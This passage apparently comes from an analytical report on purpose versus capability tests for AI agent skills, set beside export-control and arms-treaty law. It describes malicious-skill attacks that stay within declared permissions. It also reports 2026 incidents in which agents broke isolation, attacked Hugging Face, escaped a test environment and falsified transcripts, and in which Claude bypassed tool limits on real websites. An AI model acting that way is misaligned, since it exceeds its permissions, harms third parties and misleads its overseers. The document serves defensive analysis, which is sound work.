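The 157 is a lower bound. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their suspicious patterns. They also reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all of them. Most of the others in the sample contained code that never ran during the short test, so some of those may be malicious too.

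Some of the 157 may also have been harmless. When the hub study's researchers rechecked them under a stricter definition of malicious intent, they confirmed 95, judged 34 harmless and set aside the other 28 as risky or unclear. The registries had removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

The result depends much more on how many skills are malicious than on small differences between detectors. *SKILLLITE* cites Cisco figures showing that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub by March 2026, roughly 20% of the registry at the time. The table shows results for the same detector on 98,380 skills, with different numbers of malicious ones.

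| Malicious skills | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 88 | 6,192 | 1.4% |
| 157 | 146 | 6,188 | 2.3% |
| 314 | 292 | 6,178 | 4.5% |
| 1,570 | 1,460 | 6,099 | 19% |
| 19,676 (20%) | 18,299 | 4,958 | 79% |

A hub under heavy attack could reasonably block every skill that such a detector flags. On a hub where 0.16% of skills are malicious, the same policy would block more than 40 harmless skills for each malicious one.

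False alarms may also be more common in practice than in tests. In the hub study, skillspector flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills, depending on its settings. On ClawHub, it recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it had scanned. Some of those were presumably malicious, and ClawHub may use different settings.

Avoiding false alarms is not enough if a detector also misses attacks. In the hub study, ClawHub-Mod flagged none of the 591 harmless skills, but it also missed all 95 confirmed malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection.

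Low precision matters less when a flag only leads to further checks, as in MARD. Liu and colleagues' own method worked this way. Of the skills that remained after a search for suspicious patterns, 3.7% were later confirmed as malicious. Running these candidates in containers raised the share to 21% and left 762 skills, few enough for two researchers to review by hand.

Using skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 as a first screen for all 98,380 skills would cost about $114 at the hub study's prices. Most of the effort would go into checking the roughly 6,300 skills it flagged, eight times as many as Liu and colleagues reviewed by hand.

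## Broad purposes, and harm done with capabilities that fit them

A detector that compares software's capabilities with its stated purpose can only flag capabilities that don't fit that purpose. It therefore misses attacks that use only capabilities the software needs for its legitimate work.

Let A be the set of capabilities that an attack uses. A developer who follows the purpose test removes the excess, E = C − N(P), and leaves the agent with what its purpose needs. The attack can still work if:

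A ⊆ N(P)

This can happen because the attack needs very little, or because the purpose is so broad that N(P) contains nearly everything.

### SkillGuard's manifests

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) measured how many attacks remain when each agent skill can use only the permissions its job requires. Its system gives every skill a manifest, modelled on those of Android apps. Each entry names a kind of action, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and marks it as allowed, forbidden or subject to the user's approval. An entry can also set limits, such as allowing access only to files in the project's folder.

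SkillGuard enforces the manifest while the agent works:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the skill's permissions to those already in force for the session.
2. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call requires and looks for a matching entry.
3. If the call is a shell command, which could do almost anything, a separate model reads the command and any scripts it runs, then lists the permissions they require.
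4. SkillGuard blocks the call if the manifest doesn't cover it.

One of the test skills edits Word documents, so its manifest covers reading and writing files. An attacker's version adds a step that looks like a routine backup but would send the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocks the step because the manifest doesn't include posting data to the web.

The researchers ran 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark, on three programming agents, each using one of its maker's smaller models. Each skill had an "obvious" version, with a blunt malicious instruction, and a "contextual" one, with an instruction that blended into the normal work. The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of 50.

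| Agent | Contextual, unprotected | Contextual, with SkillGuard | Obvious, unprotected | Obvious, with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 | 27 | 28 | 18 |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All three, out of 150 | 53 | 31 | 55 | 27 |

Successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 overall, or by 46%. The agents also completed moderately fewer legitimate tasks. In runs with contextual attacks, they completed 108 of 124 without SkillGuard and 100 with it, and Codex accounted for the entire difference.

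These results are modest, even though the test favoured the purpose view. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe versions of the skills, so no attacker could declare extra permissions. On the other hand, the researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest covered. A real user might refuse some of these requests, so Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound. The phone studies suggest that users would refuse fairly few.

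### Attacks that stay within the manifest

The attacks that got past SkillGuard typically used only permissions the manifest declared. Pan and colleagues describe two kinds but don't report how common each was.

One kind of harm occurs when an attacker reuses a permission for a different end, as in the attack on Meta's Email-Bot. Forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger requires the same permission as sending an ordinary reply, so a check based only on permissions can't block one and allow the other.

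The other kind of harm comes from what the agent writes. In one attack, the agent was told to replace politically sensitive words in a document. This took the same permissions as a legitimate edit, which also involves reading and writing the file.

A longer list of permissions wouldn't help much. Two researchers reviewed 1,260 public skills and recorded 1,408 resources, such as files, passwords and web pages. SkillGuard's existing categories covered all but one of them. The categories describe which resource an agent uses, but these attacks differ from honest work in who receives the data or in the content of the resulting text.

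Pan and colleagues reply that permissions should specify destinations. A manifest could list the domains or web addresses a skill may contact, so that permission to use a trusted mail service would no longer let it contact every server on the internet. This would stop many thefts, including the one by the stock-market skill described earlier, which sent its queries through an attacker's relay.

Limiting a skill to the servers listed in its manifest would help less in the paper's own example. A forwarded message leaves through the user's normal mail service, which the manifest would have to list, so the limit would need to cover recipients as well as servers. The developer of a general mail skill can't know in advance whom its users will write to. A policy written for each task can name the recipient, because the user has made a request by then. The altered document isn't sent anywhere, so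 someone would have to check the edits.

### Phone-finding apps and partner surveillance

Attackers can sometimes do harm without hijacking software. In 2018, Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues published the first detailed study of the apps that people use to spy on their partners. They searched the web and app stores and identified several hundred apps that could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were "dual-use" apps, with an honest purpose such as finding a lost phone or keeping a child safe. An abuser who installs such an app on a partner's phone can track the partner's movements. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against such spying, notes that Chatterjee and colleagues also explained why antivirus and anti-spyware tools weren't enough.

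A phone finder easily passes the purpose test, since it has to know where the phone is. The scope test would flag it, along with every map, weather and taxi app that can report a location. The task test doesn't help either, because "Show me where this phone is" is the same request and requires the same action whether it comes from the owner or from an abusive partner. The difference is in who is asking and whether the person carrying the phone has agreed, which none of the three tests covers. Contextual integrity covers both, but an app can't easily find out either one.

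A seller's wider marketing sometimes reveals a harmful use. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), which compares parental-control apps from Google's store with ones distributed elsewhere, cites research that found several apps advertised for monitoring children were also promoted for spying on partners. A reviewer who read only the app store description could miss this.

Since 2018, researchers have worked on finding these apps and helping the people they harm. Members of Chatterjee's team built ISDi, a scanner that looks for dual-use apps as well as spyware. They used it in a weekly clinic run with New York City's Mayor's Office to End Gender-Based Violence, where they met 44 survivors between November 2018 and May 2019, according to Route Fifty (2019). False alarms matter less in a clinic than in an app store, because the survivor can often say who installed an app and why.

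*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to 15 languages and collected more than 51,000 apps from Google's store. Later papers give different counts of the dual-use apps among them, 854 in *Thwart Me If You Can* and 3,988 in *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*. Either figure shows that the problem goes far beyond a few disreputable products. Almansoori and colleagues also warned that many more such apps may circulate outside official stores.

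Google's store rules now allow monitoring apps only for parents watching their children and organisations managing their staff. Such apps must show a persistent notification and must not track a spouse, even with consent. The rules still rely on the seller's stated purpose, but the notification gives the person being tracked a chance to find out, whatever that stated purpose is.

### When the purpose is to help with anything

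A phone finder has a narrow purpose, but many agents are meant to do whatever their users ask. The purpose test is much less useful for judging those agents.

A product needs every capability that at least one of its intended tasks needs. If R(P) is the set of requests that purpose P covers, and N(p) is what a single request p needs, then:

N(P) = the union of N(p) over all requests p in R(P)

Each N(p) may be small, but their union grows as the purpose covers more requests. Suppose an agent has 50 tools. If its job is to summarise proposed code changes, it might need 3, which leaves 47 as excess. If its job is to maintain the whole repository, it might need 20, which leaves 30. If its job is to help with anything, each tool will be needed for some request, so E is empty, even though the agent can do the same damage as in the other two cases.

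For this last agent, most of C belongs to N(P), so a reviewer who applies the test will raise no false alarms but will also catch nothing (the false-positive rate and recall are both zero). A few capabilities might still stand out, such as the power to rewrite the agent's own permission rules.

Rejecting vague statements of purpose doesn't solve this, because "help with anything" may accurately describe a general assistant. The company that deploys the assistant can choose a narrower job for it, but the assistant then loses much of its usefulness. The company can also divide the work among several agents with a few tools each. That helps only if the agents can't pass data and instructions to one another, since together they still have all 50 tools.

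The other two tests don't depend on a product-wide purpose. A per-task policy uses N(p), which stays small, and the Agents Rule of Two doesn't use purpose at all.

### The EU AI Act's two routes

Lawmakers faced the same problem when they wrote the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, relied heavily on what a system was for, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems still do.

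Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all count as evidence, so a company can't avoid the rules by describing a harmless use in the manual and advertising the product for something else. A system is generally high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and marking students' work. Safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery, also count as high-risk.

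The same software can therefore be high-risk when one company sells it for ranking CVs and unregulated when another sells it for ranking recipes. Purpose can also exempt a system that the list would otherwise cover. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, may escape the high-risk rules unless it profiles people.

Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the risks of use for the stated purpose. A test based only on the stated purpose would ignore such misuse, as the partner-surveillance apps show.

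A large language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no specific intended purpose. ChatGPT made such models widely known while the draft was still being negotiated. The final Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It defines these by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform competently. Their providers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

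Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

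Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would fall below the threshold.

Anyone with the training records can check whether a model crosses this threshold, whatever the company says the model is for. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, since better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. The Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission may consider factors such as the model's performance in tests, its autonomy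 and the tools it can use.

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act regulates general models by capability, but it regulates specific products built on them by purpose. For example, a company that builds a CV-screening service on a language model gives that service an intended purpose, so the high-risk rules apply to it.

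The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Under that agreement, the EU is applying its capability rules well before most of its purpose rules.

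### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents from 2026 show how the purpose test might have worked if applied in advance to agents that later did something their makers hadn't intended. The investigators didn't apply the test, so the verdicts on both are this author's.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit known software flaws. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn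 how the test was scored.

In the author's judgement, the capabilities that a reviewer would have listed beforehand did not exceed the agents' purpose. The test measured hacking skill, so nobody could have called that skill excessive. The agents could also install software packages, which is a normal need in programming work.

The agents' actual capabilities did exceed the purpose. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated, but METR found that the minimal permission for installing packages let them communicate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said that its models had escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. A reviewer could have noticed the first problem by working out everything that a shared package system allowed. The scope test requires the same work, and without it the purpose test starts from an incomplete C. A reviewer using either test could not have listed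 a flaw that nobody knew about.

The mismatch between action and task was much plainer. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. A control that compared each action with the task would have provided good grounds for stopping them, as long as they couldn't get around it or mislead it. That condition matters because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

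Flagging every test from which an agent might reach the internet would have been a poor substitute. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Fortune reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which the model had reached the open internet from inside the test environment, or about one for every 47,000 runs. A reviewer would probably judge each test environment once instead of every run, so there would be far fewer false alarms than this ratio suggests, but possible access alone was clearly a weak sign of trouble.

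### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

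In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

In the author's judgement, the ability to submit forms did not clearly exceed the purpose beforehand. An agent that does ordinary work on the web has to fill in forms, and the form for sending a tip to the police works like the form for booking a table. If a particular test required Claude only to read pages, submitting anything exceeded that test's purpose, and a read-only browser would have prevented it. This verdict is less certain than the one on Hugging Face because Anthropic left out details to protect the organisations involved.

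Ways around restrictions are different because a limit on a fetching tool is a decision about what the agent should be able to reach. An agent that can get past that limit has more capability than its developer intended. A reviewer who trusted the stated limit would have missed the excess, as with OpenAI's isolated agents.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. If those evaluations can work without the live web, the access was already excessive on the strict reading of "needs". It may still have been useful, since an agent can behave differently on a copy of a website than on the real one. Anthropic may have accepted less realistic tests to make them safer.

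## How export control writes and applies intended-use tests

Long before anyone built AI agents, governments writing export controls had to choose whether to judge items by their purpose or their capability. These laws stop companies from sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. The hardest cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a pump that moves corrosive liquid around a factory may also be able to move rocket fuel.

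An official who judges the pump only by what it can do will hold up many harmless sales, but relying on the buyer's stated reason will let through buyers who lie. Most export rules therefore combine the two approaches, though they weigh them differently.

### The missile regime's capability line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement begun in 1987 that now has 35 member countries, aims to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest controls cover any complete rocket or drone that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. The regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) applies this threshold to space launchers as well as ballistic missiles, and to target drones as well as cruise missiles, regardless of why the owner wants them.

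Officials calculate the range from the design's maximum capability, assuming full tanks, the best flight path and no wind. They ignore operational restrictions and data-link limits. Suppose a maker sells a large drone for flights of up to 200 km because its radio reaches no further. If the drone can carry 500 kg and has enough fuel for 400 km, it still exceeds the threshold. A reviewer who treated AI agents this way would have disregarded the limit on Claude's web-fetching tool, a limit the model got around.

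Governments also have to consider whether a rocket could trade range for payload. A rocket advertised as carrying 400 kg over 400 km might, with less fuel, carry 500 kg over 320 km, which would also exceed the threshold.

A threshold based only on capability flags some harmless items, since a country may want a large rocket only to launch weather satellites. It also misses weapons just below the threshold. The Annex covers some of these in a second, less strict category, which includes rockets and drones with a range of 300 km even if they carry less than 500 kg.

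#### Three terms for parts and materials

Parts are harder to judge because a valve or a circuit has no range or payload of its own. The Annex uses three main terms to connect parts to missiles.

| Term | What it covers | The Annex's example |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Items with unique properties for a set purpose | Missile equipment that has no other function or use |
| "Designed or modified" | Items made to fit a particular application, even if they also suit others | A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which can also handle other corrosive fluids |
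| "Usable in" or "capable of" | Items suitable for the purpose, whatever their maker had in mind | Any memory circuit built to military specifications, which would work in a guidance system |

Let U(x) be the set of uses that item x is suitable for, D(x) the set of uses its maker designed it for, and m the use in a missile. The three conditions are roughly:

- specially designed: U(x) = {m};
- designed or modified: m ∈ D(x);
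- usable in: m ∈ U(x).

Each condition covers more items than the last, as long as items work as their makers intended. Moving from "specially designed" to "usable in" covers more parts that could end up in missiles, but also more that never will. A maker can easily escape the narrowest term by showing that the item has even one other use.

The Annex also applies something like least privilege to what comes with an approved item. The buyer may receive the minimum technology required to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The seller may later send software that fixes defects, as long as it doesn't otherwise improve what the item can do. Most programs that connect agents to MCP servers have no such rule.

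### Purpose and quantity in the weapons treaties

Chemical weapons are hard to define by capability alone because many ordinary chemicals are poisonous. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and water companies use it to disinfect drinking water.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

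The exception has a second condition, which is that the types and quantities must be consistent with the permitted purpose. If someone holds a quantity q of chemical c for purpose P, it escapes the definition only if:

P is permitted, c ∈ T(P), and q ≤ Q(P)

Here T(P) is the set of chemicals that suit the purpose, and Q(P) is the largest amount the purpose could reasonably require. This mismatch test is like the one for software, but it covers amounts as well as capabilities.

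Suppose a laboratory says it keeps a toxic chemical to test gas masks. It tests 500 masks a year and uses 0.2 grams on each, so it needs 100 grams a year. Two years' supply, plus 50% for waste, would be 300 grams. If inspectors find 60 kg, the laboratory has 200 times as much as its stated purpose can explain, so the inspectors don't have to prove what anyone intended. A chemical that has nothing to do with testing masks would fail because of its type, whatever the quantity.

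Like its software equivalent, the test can miss harmful intent. If 300 grams is enough to kill people, a dishonest laboratory can keep that much without creating any mismatch.

The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but the lists determine which ones owners must declare and inspectors may check, not which ones count as weapons. The treaty therefore covers new poisons that a ban based only on a list would miss. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only after the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, but using such an agent as a weapon was already illegal.

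The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention similarly forbids countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Quantity is a weaker guide here because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one. Inspectors can learn more from the supplies and equipment needed to grow the bacteria.

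#### Iraq's hospital supplies

Inspectors in Iraq applied this kind of test after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq said it had carried out only basic military research in biology and had no weapons programme. The UN Special Commission, which was responsible for the inspections, reported on Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria (United Nations, 1995).

Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kg of these media in 1988 and said they were for diagnosing patients in hospitals. According to Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. Hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg within the guarantee period, or less than 3% of the total.

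The Commission found other mismatches as well:

- Hospitals normally receive media in packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, because the contents spoil soon after opening. These came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.
- The shipment contained only a few types of media and left out the ones that hospitals use most.
- Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but the inspectors found evidence of more large packages bought in 1989 and 1990.
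- The health ministry had gone on buying small amounts through its usual channel. It bought kilogram quantities of two media only months after the import agency had bought over two tonnes of the same ones.

Iraq produced documents to show that the growth media had reached a health ministry store, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. It said rioters had destroyed the roughly 17 tonnes it could not account for.

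The Commission concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological weapons. The Middle East Policy Council describes the discovery of the media as the first breakthrough in the investigation. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

The purpose test worked here because the stated purpose was specific and the inspectors could compare it with records of normal use. They also had unusual powers to visit sites and demand explanations. The quantity and packaging already didn't match the stated purpose when Iraq placed the order, but the inspectors didn't discover this until about six years later. We can't tell from one case how often such a mismatch has an innocent explanation.

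### "Specially designed" in US law

The United States used the phrase "specially designed" for decades without a single clear definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US dual-use controls, proposed one in *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012). The State Department, which controls weapons exports, would use the same definition as far as possible. The final version took effect in October 2013.

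The agencies wanted a definition that exporters, prosecutors and juries could apply without working out what an engineer had intended. Intent is hard to establish years later, when the engineer may have left and records may be incomplete. A test of design intent can also treat two identical parts differently because their makers had different customers in mind. The agencies therefore preferred measurable properties and facts about how an item is used.

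The definition has two steps, which officials call "catch" and "release". The first step catches an item if:

1. development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or functions described in the control list; or
2. it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a controlled item.

The second step releases a part or similar item that meets any one of several conditions. For example, it releases screws, washers and springs whatever machine they belong to, and any part that does the same job, in an equivalent form, as a part in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production.

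Suppose a company makes a hinge for a fighter aircraft. The first step catches the hinge because it is a part for a controlled item. The second step releases it if an equivalent hinge is already used on a civilian airliner that the strict controls don't cover. An official can check this without asking why the company designed the hinge.

For complete products, the "peculiarly responsible" test acts as both catch and release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs*, so no second step can exclude them. Suppose the list includes cameras specially designed to withstand a certain level of radiation. A camera that owes this ability to properties its maker developed is covered, even if most buyers are hospitals. Under the missile regime's explanation of "specially designed", the hospital use would be enough to exclude it.

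Intent still has some role in the second step, which also releases a part that its maker developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or as a general-purpose part with no particular product in mind. The maker must support this with documents from the time of development, so a company can't invent a civilian purpose after learning that it needs a licence. Developers of agent tools could borrow this requirement, since a reason recorded when somebody adds a capability is more credible than one written for a reviewer.

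### Catch-all controls and what an exporter must know

No control list can cover every useful item, because a weapons programme also needs ordinary pumps, computers and steel. Catch-all controls therefore require a licence for unlisted items when the buyer will put them to certain uses. These rules depend on end use, meaning what the recipient will do with an item, not on what the item was designed for.

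In the United States, Part 744 of the export regulations contains most of these controls. They cover uses such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in certain countries. An exporter needs a licence if the government says one is required, or if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. An exporter can't avoid knowledge by refusing to look at warning signs.

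*Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) divides its catch-all controls between two articles. Article 4 covers weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. Article 5, new in 2021, covers surveillance technology that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

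The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that either the authorities or the exporter can trigger Article 5. The table compares the conditions.

| Rule | What the exporter knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 744 | The government has said that a licence is necessary, or the exporter is aware of at least a high probability of a forbidden use | The exporter needs a licence |
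| EU Articles 4 and 5 | The authorities have said that the items are or may be intended for a listed use | The exporter needs a licence |
| EU Articles 4 and 5 | The exporter is aware that the items are intended for a listed use | The exporter must tell the authorities, who decide whether a licence is necessary |
| National laws that the EU regulation permits | The exporter has grounds for suspecting a listed use | The exporter needs a licence, in countries that have adopted this stricter rule |

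The standard of knowledge works much like the threshold in a malware detector. Lowering it to suspicion leads exporters to report more harmless sales, while raising it to near certainty lets more dangerous sales through. A low standard also gives companies a reason to investigate their customers, whereas under a high one they can benefit from knowing little. For this reason, exporters in both systems are also expected to make inquiries.

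### The intrusion software case

The best-known dispute about capability and purpose in software began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (now 42) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. In December 2013, the group added controls aimed at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments.

Under the new definition, "intrusion software" must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract data, change data, or alter the way a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

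The countries controlled the products that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, since a person with an infected phone might unknowingly carry it across a border.

Security researchers objected that this definition described much of their own work. It relied on what the software did, and attackers and defenders needed software that did the same things. Companies hire penetration testers to look for weaknesses by attacking their systems, and these testers have to get past the same protections as a criminal. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove it is real, then sends the details to the software's maker. If the maker is in another country, that message could count as an export of controlled technology.

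In 2015 the United States proposed rules that would have required a licence to send the controlled tools to any country except Canada. Companies and researchers submitted hundreds of mostly critical comments, and the government renegotiated the controls with its partners instead of adopting the proposal. The controls had already affected researchers elsewhere. HP withdrew that year as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because the controls were difficult to comply with.

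#### Exclusions for defenders

In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries changed the text in three ways:

- The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure, in which someone reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair.
- They also no longer apply to cyber incident response, in which people exchange the information they need to deal with an attack.
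- The controls on software exclude programs that only provide updates which the system's owner or operator has authorised.

The countries also replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", which more precisely describes what an attacker does with infected machines. They kept the underlying definition of intrusion software, so a capability test still determines what the controls might cover, but they added exclusions for certain purposes.

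The United States adopted its version in October 2021, effective the following March. The rule requires licences for the listed tools, with a broad exception for cybersecurity exports. The exception has limits for certain countries and for government customers in many of them. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool against an information system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator.

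Suppose a company sells an attack tool to a testing firm in a friendly country. The exception applies if a bank has hired the firm to test its network, but not if the seller has reason to know that the firm will break into the bank without permission. The tool and the commands could be identical in both cases, so the rule depends on the consent of the party the tool affects, which was also the deciding factor with phone-finding apps.

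The seller still has to find out whether the bank has consented. A tester can show a signed contract with the bank, which is better evidence than a general promise to use the tool responsibly. A dishonest buyer could forge a contract, but the seller can call the bank to check.

### Europe's guidelines on surveillance technology

The EU's export control list includes intrusion software and several other surveillance products. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain how exporters should deal with products that aren't on the list. Such a product falls under Article 5 only if it is "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunication systems.

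Under the EU's surveillance guidelines, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other possible uses. The phrase has different meanings elsewhere. In the missile regime, the product must have no other use. In the US rules for complete products, it must have the properties responsible for the controlled performance or function. An exporter who applied one regime's definition under another could easily reach the wrong answer.

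Products for billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition, even though someone might use them to spy. So does an ordinary video camera, but a complete system that combines cameras with AI could be covered. If officials judged each component on its own, a seller could avoid the control by shipping the cameras and the recognition software separately. Two harmless agent skills can likewise form a risky combination.

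Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse. The possibility of misuse isn't enough. The exporter must assess the facts of each case, not just a theoretical risk, and take steps to get enough information to judge that risk. The wider EU guidance on military exports suggests looking at the human rights records of both the buyer and the country.

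This approach avoids most of the false alarms that the first intrusion software controls were likely to cause. But it also excludes a product designed for legitimate network management, even if a government buys it to watch dissidents. The buyer's record would then be more informative than the product's design, but Article 5 applies only if the product meets the definition.

### AI models and chips

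The United States has tried both approaches on AI within two years. In January 2025 it issued a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have controlled the export of model weights (a model's parameters). The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers haven't published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

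That is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. By the usual estimate of training compute, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the export control's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance, so the control set a capability threshold, as the missile regime does, using an indirect measurement. A developer couldn't avoid the control by selling the model only for translation or customer service.

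The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also relied on cloud companies to notice what their customers were doing. It listed as a warning sign any case in which a company was about to provide computing to train a controlled model for a customer based in certain countries.

Industry and several US allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

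#### The May 2025 guidance on training

On the day of that announcement, the government set out how existing catch-all controls apply to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement* (2025) concerns customers based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A licence may be necessary if someone knows that a model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence end use or user, and then does any of the following:

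- exports advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them to train the model for such a customer;
- transfers chips that are already abroad to that use;
- as a US person, provides support or services for the training.

Because the guidance set no minimum amount of compute, it could cover much smaller models than the January rule did. It could also leave out a far more powerful model if nobody knew of a forbidden use for it.

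Purpose is especially hard to establish at this stage. A company that trains a general-purpose model may not have decided how to use it, and the same weights can later be used to answer customers' questions or analyse intercepted messages. The cloud company sees a large order for computing and a customer's explanation. The Bureau warned exporters not to "self-blind" and published warning signs, but the signs help only when the customer leaves some evidence.

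The guidance adds a penalty that doesn't require proof of a violation. The government can put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that could support forbidden uses. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive US technology.

#### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the government moved back towards measurable criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the most advanced US-controlled chips, but they could still use them remotely.

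An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or the embargoed countries, even if it doesn't know what those companies will do with that power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

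A company can't stay below the threshold by spreading the work across several sites. If data centres are linked to share resources and work as one, their computing power is added together. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips arrive, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.

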